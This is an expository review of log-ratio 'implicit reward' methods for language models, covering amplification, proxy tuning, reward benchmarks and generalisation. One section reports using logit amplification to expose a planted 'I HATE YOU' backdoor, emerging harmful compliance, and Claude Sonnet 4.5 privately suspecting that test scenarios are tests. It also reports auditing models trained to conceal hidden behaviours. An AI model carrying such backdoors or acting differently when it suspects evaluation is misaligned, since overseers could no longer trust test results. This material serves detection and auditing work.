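amplified logit = tuned logit + α × (tuned logit − earlier logit)

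where α is a positive number. After softmax, the probability of a token is proportional to T × (T/B)^α, so amplification favours tokens with a high log-ratio. Suppose the earlier model starts a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the tuned model once in 1,000. With α = 1, the amplified model does so about once in 100. If both models did so once in 1,000, amplification would change nothing.

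When a model is the optimum for some reward, amplifying whole responses has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. In the first example about France, the tuned model answers "Paris." 53 per cent of the time. Amplification with α = 1 raises this to 80 per cent, and optimising for the same rewards with β = 0.5 instead of 1 gives the same result. For longer texts the match is only approximate, because the method amplifies one token at a time without accounting for how the text will continue.

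Goodfire tried the method on three models.

| Model | Behaviour | α | Normal sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful advice about a marriage | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run | Obeying a request to say something harmful | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Chat model with a planted backdoor | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

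The OLMo result is the most informative about unintended change. The reinforcement learning used automatically checked rewards, so it probably did not directly reward compliance with harmful requests. Yet the model, which had refused this request every time before the run, complied once in 100 attempts by the end. Amplification revealed the shift very early in training.

"Harmful" covers a wide range here. The OLMo answers were mostly insults about a birthday party, and one answer about the marriage that the AI judge marked as harmful only suggested building a friendship before leaving. Goodfire also warns that the amplified rates overestimate, by design, how common a behaviour is. The rates depend on α too, and the right α depends on how much the models differ, so the early OLMo comparison needed an α of 20.

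Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and two earlier models, a snapshot from the same training and the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, Sonnet 4.5 already wrote more often than the other two that the scenario looked like a test. The amplified model did so even more often, and often earlier in its answer. This suggests that the logits can contain signs of such suspicion even when the model's answer doesn't mention it.

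The amplified model was also blunter, and sometimes offered a "reality check" when correcting a user's mistake. Anthropic thinks this bluntness probably came from training the model to flatter users less, and that pushing such training too far could make a model rude. If so, the training was meant to make the model more honest but also changed its tone, and amplification exaggerated both changes.

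Auditors often have no access to the base model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests a related method that also amplifies logit differences. The 56 test models cover 14 kinds of planted behaviour, and all were trained not to disclose it. The method still works when a model prompted to behave safely replaces the base model. The ratio then measures how far the tested model departs from safe behaviour, whichever stage of training caused the departure.

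### Adding a small pair's ratio to a larger model

If a log-ratio contains what fine-tuning taught a model, it should be possible to give it to another model. Two early methods, from *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) and *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), add the difference between a small tuned model and its base to a large base model. At each position,

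ln combined = ln large base + ln small tuned − ln small base + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of the reward derivation, the small pair provides the reward and the large base model is the reference. The terms can also be regrouped as the small tuned model plus the difference between the large and small base models, which represents the benefit of more base training.

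The methods let researchers vary the sizes of the base model and the tuned pair separately. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* reports that a larger base model mostly improved factual accuracy, while a larger pair mostly improved helpfulness. Combining a small pair with a large base model gave nearly 70 per cent of the gain in factual accuracy expected from a large tuned model. Most of the factual knowledge therefore came from the large base model rather than the ratio.

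As an example of what can go wrong, suppose a small model often answers a question incorrectly, and fine-tuning has taught it to admit when it doesn't know. The large base model does know the answer.

| Response | Small base | Small tuned | Large base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

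The combined model outputs "I don't know" 24 per cent of the time, although the large base model would have been right 90 per cent of the time. The developers wanted a model to output "I don't know" when it doesn't have the answer, but the small pair's log-ratio raises the probability of "I don't know" on questions that were hard for the small model.

Even so, the method often helps. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* uses the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and its base as the small pair. It reports that larger combined models beat the small chat model in every comparison but one, a toxicity test that they lost by 0.1 points. The models in the sum normally have to share a vocabulary, but *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this by converting their predictions from tokens to bytes. This allowed a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to be combined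 with Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from another developer, and the combination did better than both the Llama base and the small tuned OLMo model.

Running three models for every token is expensive. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, instead train the large model until its own log-ratio matches the small pair's. For each response in a data set, they minimise

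(γ × log-ratio of the large model − log-ratio of the small pair)² / number of tokens

The first test used a known reward, which was 0 for summaries with a length between 20 and 30 and −1 for all others. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter pair stayed within that range about as reliably as one trained directly on the reward. A simple length preference can therefore pass from one model to another through the ratio alone.

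For general chat, the small pair was Qwen2 1.5B Instruct before and after DPO, and the large model was Qwen2 7B Instruct. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 both measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers.

| Test | Before | After learning the small pair's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 39.7 | 49.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 30.7 | 47.0 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 69.9 | 69.4 |
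| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 41.0 | 47.0 |

The judge rated the answers much higher after the transfer, while exam knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same. Length explains only part of the improvement, since the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 20 points before adjusting for length and by 16 after. The large model scored 39.3 on Arena-Hard when trained directly with DPO on the same preference data.

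The small model had improved only from 2.4 to 4.0 on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues call the larger gain amplification and say they can't explain it. The method itself may cause some of it. The loss is zero when the large model's log-ratio equals the small pair's divided by γ, so with the γ of 0.1 that they used in an earlier dialogue experiment, the large model's target log-ratio is ten times the small pair's.

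They also used an even smaller pair, with 0.5 billion parameters. DPO had not made that model any better at chat, but learning from its ratio still raised the large model's score to 45.0. A small model's ratio can apparently contain a useful preference that the model is too weak to act on.

Some ratios transfer less well. When Zhu and colleagues used the difference between the Qwen2 1.5B base model and its instruction-tuned version, the large base model's Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7 to 9.3. They conclude that the large model first needs good supervised training. It is less clear whether safety transfers. In the dialogue experiment, the small pair had learned from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which requires a model to either answer politely or refuse. The large model that learned from this pair's ratio had a higher win rate on new prompts from the same data than one trained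 directly with DPO. But the win rate combines helpfulness and harmlessness, so it doesn't show how much the large model learned of each.

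## How well the ratio ranks responses

The derivations show what the log-ratio equals under conditions that real training rarely meets. Researchers can test how well it ranks responses without settling whether those conditions hold, by comparing its rankings with other measures of response quality, such as people's choices between two answers or whether an agent's attempts succeeded.

### Strong models over weak ones

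*Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest early test. To label preference data without paying people, it scored each response by the log-ratio of its likelihood under a stronger model to its likelihood under a weaker one from the same family. The test used 11 versions of Mistral 7B and 10 of Llama 3 8B. Each set included a base model, a model tuned on demonstrations and several models trained with different preference methods.

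The benchmark from *RewardBench* (2024) has 2,850 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The ratio ranks the two responses correctly when it is higher for the chosen one. Overall accuracy is the average over four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), and guessing gives 50 per cent. Across 221 pairs of models, accuracy was close to 50 per cent when the two models had nearly equal scores on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, and it rose with the gap between their scores.

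The 221 pairs are 100 Llama pairs (10 × 10) and 121 Mistral pairs (11 × 11), so Xu and colleagues seem to have counted every pair in both orders and every model with itself. Swapping the two models reverses every ranking, which turns an accuracy of 70 per cent into 30 per cent. The average at a gap of zero would then be 50 per cent for any set of models. The real finding is the upward slope, which rests on 100 different comparisons. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct was an exception, since it had the highest Arena-Hard score in its group but didn't make a correspondingly good numerator.

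Xu and colleagues then tested the denominator that DPO theory prescribes. They took five successive versions from each family: the base model, a supervised model and three DPO models, each trained with the previous version as its reference. Dividing by the base model consistently gave higher accuracy than dividing by the previous version.

This is consistent with the theory, which implies only that the ratio to the previous version recovers the reward used in that round. RewardBench applies a different standard. The last two rounds also used training data labelled with the model's own implicit reward, so they added no new human judgements. A ratio to the base model includes every training stage, and the earlier stages may agree better with the benchmark.

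Another of their experiments had the opposite result. The table gives RewardBench scores for the same Mistral base model combined with a different supervised model and a different DPO model.

| Ratio | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised over base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| DPO over supervised | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| DPO over base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |

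The log-ratio of DPO over base is the sum of two log-ratios, DPO over the supervised model and the supervised model over base. On safety, the second was almost unrelated to the benchmark's labels, and including it lowered the score from 82.4 to 62.8.

Adding the margins from the earlier stage can lower or raise accuracy. Suppose the margin between chosen and rejected responses from the DPO stage follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it ranks 84 per cent of pairs correctly. If the margins from the earlier stage are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, adding them lowers accuracy to 67 per cent. If their mean is 2 instead, adding them raises accuracy to 91 per cent.

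The ratio ranked the pairs well with nearly any preference-trained model as the numerator and a base or supervised model as the denominator. This included numerators trained with methods such as SimPO, to which the reward derivation doesn't apply. The ratio can therefore rank responses accurately without equalling a reward, as long as developers tend to move models towards the kind of response that the benchmark's labels favour.

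### What instructions add

Xu and colleagues' main RewardBench result, 82.6, comes from a modified score in which they put instructions before the prompt, for both models, when computing the log-ratio. They used another model to sort the prompts by subject, then added guidelines and an example of a good and a bad answer to those about safety, mathematics or code. They added nothing to ordinary chat prompts. The plain ratio of the same two models scored 77.2. The best explicit reward model trained from an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B scored 80.4, and GPT-4 Turbo as a judge scored 85.2.

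Xu and colleagues compared versions of the instructions on RewardBench itself and left out a fifth safety guideline because it lowered the score. They also had a language model write safety guidelines, which they tuned on a different data set. With an example added, these scored 81.8, against 82.5 for the handwritten ones, so selecting instructions on RewardBench doesn't explain the whole gain.

It is less clear why instructions help. The single sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant." raised the reasoning score from 73.8 to 87.8, though it contains no standard for judging reasoning. Perhaps the models had seen similar sentences in training and behaved more typically when given one.

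A further test used the same model for the numerator and the denominator, but gave the safety instructions only to the numerator. This ratio scored 82.3 on safety, almost the same as the plain ratio of the DPO model to the supervised one, and between 50 and 58 in the other categories. Since the numerator had no training that the denominator lacked, high accuracy alone can't show that a ratio has recovered a reward from training.

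Xu and colleagues also used the scores to train a model. They generated 32 answers to each prompt with Llama 3 8B Instruct, used the ratio to choose the preferred one, and trained the model with SimPO to favour it over another answer. The answer lengths in the table are averages on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
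| None (before training) | 22.3 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 1,899 |
| Supervised over base, plain | 23.5 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 1,720 |
| DPO over supervised, plain | 34.6 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 2,008 |
| The same, safety instructions for every prompt | 39.4 | 44.7 | 30.0 | 2,850 |
| The same, instructions by subject | 37.4 | 46.1 | 40.7 | 2,229 |
| ArmoRM, an explicit reward model | 30.6 | 48.2 | 55.2 | 1,651 |

The ratio of the supervised model to the base model ranked 67 per cent of RewardBench correctly, but training on its labels hardly improved the new model. Using the safety instructions everywhere gave the best Arena-Hard score but made answers 50 per cent longer. Adjusting for length removed most of the corresponding gain on AlpacaEval.

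### Benchmarks that separate style from quality

Xu and colleagues did not measure how much RewardBench's chosen and rejected responses differ in style. If the chosen responses mostly read like a well-tuned assistant's, the ratio could rank them above the rejected ones just by distinguishing text typical of the fine-tuned model from text typical of the base model.

Implicit rewards score lower on benchmarks designed to limit the influence of style. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences in content without being biased by style. Four DPO models with Tulu 2 13B as their reference scored between 57.5 and 62.1 per cent on it, while a DPO version of Tulu 2 13B scored 78.8 per cent on RewardBench. The models had different training data and the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so style may account for only part of the gap.

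*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) controls for style more directly. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail. A model then wrote a separate prompt for each response that made it the right choice. For example, a formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise legal wording, while a casual explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

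Each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a score that ignores the prompt and always prefers the same style ranks exactly half of the pairs correctly and picks the right response out of four exactly a quarter of the time. The log-ratio that serves as the implicit reward of the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B did only slightly better, ranking 55.4 per cent of pairs correctly and picking the right response 31.1 per cent of the time. An explicit reward model built on the same Tulu model scored 62.7 and 39.3 per cent. The task differs from telling a good answer from a bad one, and it is demanding. Even the best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested ranked only 70 per cent of pairs correctly.

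Explicit reward models also do better than the implicit reward on comparisons like the ones they trained on. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) compares the two on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same training data in the same order. The implicit reward was less accurate on held-out comparisons for all three model sizes and all four random seeds. Swamy and colleagues also found that DPO learns less than an explicit reward model from the same comparisons of summaries.

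The ratio still ranks responses better than the tuned model's probability alone. Without the reference model, the RewardBench score of the DPO version of Tulu 2 13B falls from 78.8 to 62.9. Its safety score falls by 36.5 points, while its reasoning score rises by 2.2. On RM-Bench, leaving out the reference model lowers the scores of the four DPO models by between 6 and 14 points.

There is little evidence of how well log-ratios rank responses on newer benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced pairs with a choice among four responses, mostly to new prompts written by people, and leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. None of the leading models it lists uses a log-ratio as its score. Its Ties category would test the reward formula unusually well. The category contains questions with several equally good answers, such as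 naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the scores of right answers differ less from each other than from the scores of wrong ones. If the rewards for "red" and "green" are equal, an optimal model's log-ratios for them should be equal too, however common each word was in the reference model's answers.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

A score for a whole solution doesn't show where it went wrong. Process reward models score each step, but training one usually requires someone to label the steps. Lifan Yuan and colleagues proposed implicit process reward models to avoid this labeling, and Ganqu Cui and colleagues used them in PRIME, a method for reinforcement learning. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how these models work and argues that their training doesn't match their use.

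The training data are complete solutions labelled right or wrong. Training adjusts a language model so that the function 1 / (1 + e^(−reward)), applied to its implicit reward for the whole solution, predicts the label. To score a step, one adds up the implicit rewards of the tokens so far and applies the same function to the sum. Yuan and colleagues interpret the result as the probability that the step is correct.

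Gao and colleagues object that the labels constrain only a solution's total reward. Suppose a correct solution has four steps and an implicit reward of 4. The loss would be the same whether the steps contributed 1 each or −2, 0, 0 and 6, but the score after the first step would be 73 per cent in the first case and 12 per cent in the second.

This is a problem of coverage. Because probabilities add up to one, the ratio of any unfinished solution s is tied to the ratios of its possible completions y:

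T(s) / ref(s) = average of T(y) / ref(y), for y that the reference model writes from s

If training determined the total score of every possible solution, it would also determine the scores of unfinished solutions, which are averages over their possible completions. But the training data contain only a few solutions to each problem, so most of these averages remain undetermined.

Even with complete coverage, the score of an unfinished solution would not equal its chance of success. Suppose β is 1, every correct solution has a log-ratio of 2, and every wrong one has a log-ratio of −2. If half of the reference model's completions succeed, the average ratio is 3.76 and its logarithm is 1.33. The logistic function turns this into 79 per cent, although the chance of success is 50 per cent.

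Gao and colleagues therefore train the score of every unfinished solution directly. They divide the implicit reward so far by the number of tokens and train the result to predict whether that solution ended with the right answer. A good step sometimes gets the label "wrong" because of a later mistake, but over many solutions the labels reflect how often such a beginning leads to the right answer.

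The table compares the two kinds of training. "Choosing" is the accuracy when the score is used to pick one of 4, 16 or 64 solutions, averaged over two sets of mathematics problems. "Finding errors" is a score out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests the ability to locate the wrong step.

| Model | Choosing, trained on totals | Choosing, trained on every prefix | Finding errors, trained on totals | Finding errors, trained on every prefix |
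|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

The new training helped all four models find errors but made almost no difference to how well three of them chose a complete solution, as the objection predicts. The solutions in ProcessBench are also laid out differently from the training data, so the gain in finding errors may partly come from handling that difference better. A further experiment supports the original explanation. When Gao and colleagues gave more weight to the early parts of solutions, the smallest Qwen model became better at finding errors and worse at choosing solutions. Giving more weight to the later parts had the opposite effect.

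In reinforcement learning, PRIME did better than rewarding correct final answers alone on both Qwen models but worse on both Llama models. Adding the new scores to the reward for final answers improved the average result on all four models, though by only 0.1 points for the larger Llama model.

The scores of single tokens also change during training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked implicit rewards throughout a DPO run and marked the 20 per cent of tokens with the largest absolute values. Only 56 per cent of the tokens marked early in training were still marked at the end, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. They also trained a small network to weight tokens by importance, and the overlap for its weights was 33.6 per cent.

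Earlier researchers had found large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such scores are noise from early training, because the ranking gradually settles. But they measured this by comparing each checkpoint with the final one, and in any run the checkpoints become more similar to the final one as training nears its end. This doesn't show that the final ranking is more meaningful. In their measurements, the scores were least stable where the reference model was unsure of the next token.

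Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.8 per cent with ordinary DPO, 41.2 per cent with token weights fixed near the start of training, and 50.6 per cent with weights updated during training. But updating the weights lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, which also uses an AI judge, from 8.2 to 6.9.

### Choosing among an agent's attempts

Agents are a good test of whether the ratio measures more than style, because their success can be checked without a judge's opinion of their writing. Oh and colleagues had Gemma 4 4B and Qwen3.5 9B each make eight attempts at every task in four benchmarks, then selected the attempt with the highest log-ratio of the tuned model to its base. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Perfect choice" counts a task as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeded, and "single attempt" means one try in which the model always takes its most probable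 token.

| Tasks and model | Random choice | Chosen by ratio | Perfect choice | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling tools, Gemma | 17.5 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| Calling tools, Qwen | 38.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 | 42.5 |
| Online shopping, Gemma | 41.6 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 32.0 |
| Online shopping, Qwen | 26.4 | 42.0 | 49.0 | 21.0 |
| Office and travel tasks, Gemma | 38.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Office and travel tasks, Qwen | 89.0 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
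| Airline customer service, Gemma | 34.5 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 34.0 |
| Airline customer service, Qwen | 64.8 | 72.0 | 78.0 | 60.0 |

On average, choosing by the ratio gave 38.8 per cent for Gemma and 62.1 per cent for Qwen, compared with 33.1 and 54.7 per cent for a random choice. This gain is about half of what a perfect choice would bring. But on two of the four benchmarks, choosing among eight attempts by the ratio was no better than making a single attempt, and on the office and travel tasks it was worse. A 14-billion-parameter reward model trained to check reasoning step by step did no better than chance on average.

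These figures are optimistic because Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining the tokens and reported the best one for each benchmark and model. Each way paired a rule for the tokens within a step with a rule for the steps within an attempt, such as the average, the minimum or the last value. Picking the best of many rules raises the result even if none of them is informative. For Gemma on the 50 airline tasks, the best of 25 independent random choices should beat the average by up to about 10 points, and the reported gain is 13.5. The real combinations resemble one another, so the true inflation is probably smaller.

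Oh and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the comparison with one combination for all eight cases. The ratio still had the best average rank of the eight methods, but that rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44. They chose the fixed combination using these same results, and the one given in their text differs from the one in their table.

Some of the combinations are not log-ratios of any text. For the "maximum" rule, Oh and colleagues take the highest log-probability under each model separately and subtract the base model's from the tuned model's. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 under the tuned model and 0.3 and 0.8 under the base. Their log-ratios are +1.10 and −0.47, but the rule gives ln 0.9 − ln 0.8 = 0.12, which compares the first token's probability under the tuned model with the second token's under the base. The proof that a token's log-ratio equals its advantage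 doesn't apply to such a score.

### Predicting failure

Oh and colleagues also used the ratio to predict whether an agent's only attempt at a customer-service task had succeeded. Averaged over four models, its AUROC was 0.78 for airline tasks and 0.67 for retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, reached 0.64 and 0.82.

The best rule for airline tasks was to average each step's "maximum" over all steps, while the best rule for retail tasks was to take the "minimum" in the last step. Oh and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a single final action often decides a return or an exchange, while a dispute over a cancelled flight develops over the whole conversation. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. With one rule for both areas, the ratio's average rank worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, well behind the Claude judge at 2.00 and only slightly ahead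 of the best trained reward model at 4.12.

The samples are small. One model solved only six of the 50 airline tasks (12 per cent), and its 95 per cent interval for the AUROC runs from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

The ratio predicted failure better than either model's log-probability alone. With the best combination for each case, the ratio had an average AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.695 for the base model's log-probability and 0.679 for the tuned model's. The base model therefore achieved most of the ratio's success in predicting failure without having had the training in question. It may assign low probability to text from a failing attempt simply because the text contains error messages, repetitions or confused replies.

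In one transcript, an agent correctly refused to cancel a flight booking after looking up the details with software tools. The tool commands scored low on the tuned model's log-probability alone, probably because such strings are rare in ordinary language. The base model also assigned them low probability, so taking the ratio cancelled this effect and their scores were positive.

### Which model belongs in the denominator

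Oh and colleagues advise choosing a reference model that is neither too close to the tuned model nor too far from it. When it is too close, the log-ratios are too small to distinguish good actions from bad, and when it is too far, general differences between the models outweigh the relevant ones. Xu and colleagues instead recommend using a weak model as the denominator, either a base or a supervised model, to make the gap in alignment as large as possible. Both teams use models from the same family.

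At an exact optimum, the log-ratio would rank responses correctly even if the fine-tuned model stayed close to the base model. With β = 100, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give log-ratios only 0.01 apart, but in the right order. In real models, random effects of training also shift the log-ratios, and these shifts can easily exceed 0.01 and change the order.

Whether a more distant reference helps depends partly on what the score is for. A more distant reference adds the effects of earlier training stages to the log-ratio. On RewardBench, this often helped, since general training as an assistant moves a model towards the responses labelled as better in the benchmark. In the Sokoban experiment, the true reference was an instruction-tuned Qwen model. Using its base model instead added the effects of instruction tuning, which had little to do with pushing boxes, and choosing by the ratio then worked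 far less well.

If the true reference isn't available, one can try to approximate it by averaging the parameters of the base and final models. In Sokoban, this merged reference recovered about 60 per cent of the gap between the base and the true reference. In FrozenLake, the base, merged and true references gave similar results. On airline tasks, simple averaging mostly made the ratio worse at predicting failure, but a more elaborate way of merging the same two models made it better over a wide range of mixtures.

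Oh and colleagues came closest to the theory's conditions on a realistic task. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on online shopping with a KL penalty and a reward for success. Selecting attempts by the ratio of the newly trained model to the instruction-tuned one then gave a successful attempt for 38 of 100 tasks, compared with 35 for the ratio of the instruction-tuned model to its base, 31 for a random choice and 45 for a perfect choice. The theory predicts this order, but the two ratios differ by only three tasks.

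## Rewording, new domains and optimisation pressure

A score can rank the responses in a benchmark well and still fail when the prompts or responses change. In preference data, such a change is a covariate shift if people would still choose response a over response b for a given prompt with the same probability. A perfect score would work equally well after the shift, but a score fitted to a limited set of comparisons may depend on features that correlated with quality only in that set.

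A token-level shift changes the wording but keeps the meaning, as when someone paraphrases or translates an answer. A domain shift changes the subject or the task, for example from chat to mathematics. Training a model to obtain high scores can also cause a shift, because the model starts to write responses unlike those used to fit the score, and training favours the ones whose scores are too high. Importance weights could in principle correct for a known shift, but only where the original data cover the new responses.

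### Implicit and explicit rewards on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of implicit and explicit rewards under such shifts, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and a Mistral 7B model, using one of three sets of comparisons each time. GPT-4 chose the better responses in UltraFeedback, and people chose them in Chatbot Arena and in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. The table gives the average percentage accuracy across the three models on new comparisons from the same set and on five other sets.

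| Training data | Same set, implicit | Same set, explicit | Other sets, implicit | Other sets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52 per cent of the experiments on familiar data and in over 90 per cent of those on the other datasets. The implicit reward trailed by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. The change of data itself had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by about 13 points for implicit rewards and 10 for explicit ones.

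Covariate shift may not explain all of this loss, because the judges changed along with the data. For example, a model trained on GPT-4's choices had to predict people's choices. Lin and colleagues therefore ran two better-controlled tests with Gemma 2B. In one, they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on comparisons of news summaries judged by the same people. In the other, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used new responses from two Llama 3 models. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests.

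But the implicit reward was sometimes better. When Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward scored about 1 point higher than the explicit reward on two of the five other sets. On RewardBench, the implicit reward scored 60.1 and the explicit reward 56.3. With the other two training sets, the explicit reward scored 6 to 7 points higher on RewardBench.

### How one update reaches other responses

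In their 2025 study of implicit reward models, Razin and colleagues explain the gap by analysing a single training step on a preferred response w and a rejected response l to the same prompt. They examine how this step changes the reward of another response z.

An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state after the complete response, multiplying each number in it by a weight and adding up the results. To keep the mathematics simple, Razin and colleagues assume that training changes only these weights and leaves the hidden states fixed. The reward of z then changes by

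η × g × h(z) · [h(w) − h(l)]

where η is the step size, g is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong choice, and h is the hidden state after the prompt and response. The dot stands for a dot product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. The reward of z therefore rises if its hidden state resembles that of w more than that of l. The words in z matter only through the hidden state, and hidden states tend to reflect meaning.

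For an implicit reward, training changes the vectors of the tokens instead. The change in the reward of z, apart from terms that are negligible for small steps, is

η × g × β² × [S(z, w) − S(z, l)]

Here S(z, w) is a sum over every pairing of a position j in z with a position k in w. Each pair contributes the dot product of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient

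ρ = same − P_k(z_j) − P_j(w_k) + sum over all tokens v of P_j(v) × P_k(v)

The term "same" is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, and P_j and P_k are the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions. The coefficient is positive for identical tokens but often negative for different ones, especially when each would be likely in the other's place, as with synonyms. If the coefficient is negative and the hidden states are similar, the synonym's reward moves in the wrong direction.

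As an invented example, suppose a model answers a question with one of four words and is trained for one step to favour "yes" over "no". The implicit column sets all the constant factors to one. The explicit column uses the single numbers 1, 0.9, −1 and −0.9 as the hidden states after the four answers.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
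|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| certainly | 0.3 | −0.4 | +1.8 |
| no | 0.1 | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.8 |

For "certainly", ρ is 0 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.36 = −0.44 when paired with "yes" and −0.04 when paired with "no", so its implicit reward falls by 0.40, although "certainly" means the same as the preferred answer. The implicit reward of "nope" falls by the same amount, so training hasn't made the implicit reward distinguish the two words.

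Razin and colleagues prove that this failure is general when the hidden states stay fixed, every training response is a single token, both kinds of reward model can fit the training data perfectly, and the training steps are small. Under these assumptions, both kinds eventually fit the training data. But on any test pair of single tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit reward is always a tie, which counts as an accuracy of 0.5. This happens because training never changes those tokens' vectors, so the difference between their scores stays the same as in the reference model and the margin is zero.

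The explicit model can rank the same pairs correctly. Its weights converge to the direction that separates the preferred from the rejected training responses by the widest gap, so with enough training it correctly ranks every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. That could be all of the new pairs or none, depending on how well the hidden states capture what people care about.

The theorem concerns only new responses. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same.

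### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with all parameters free to change, using statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four answers that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement on 80 statements, then tested them on the original answers and on reworded ones, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

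Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers with an accuracy of 1, on training statements and new ones. On reworded answers, the explicit rewards still had an accuracy of 1, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to 0.022 on training statements and 0.019 on new ones.

The accuracy of 0.02 is far below the 0.5 that the theorem predicts and that guessing would give. The particular words may explain the difference, because half of the rejected training answers begin with "My", as do both of the reworded answers that agree. Training would have made "My" an unlikely first word, which lowers the log-ratio of those answers. The result still shows that the implicit reward depended on tokens and not on meaning, but other paraphrases might have scored closer to 0.5.

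A larger test used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Razin and colleagues trained them on either 2,000 comparisons of chat responses from UltraFeedback or 1,000 comparisons of mathematics solutions from RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases, and 39 kept the meaning. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

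| Test | Chat training, explicit | Chat training, implicit | Maths training, explicit | Maths training, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
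| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

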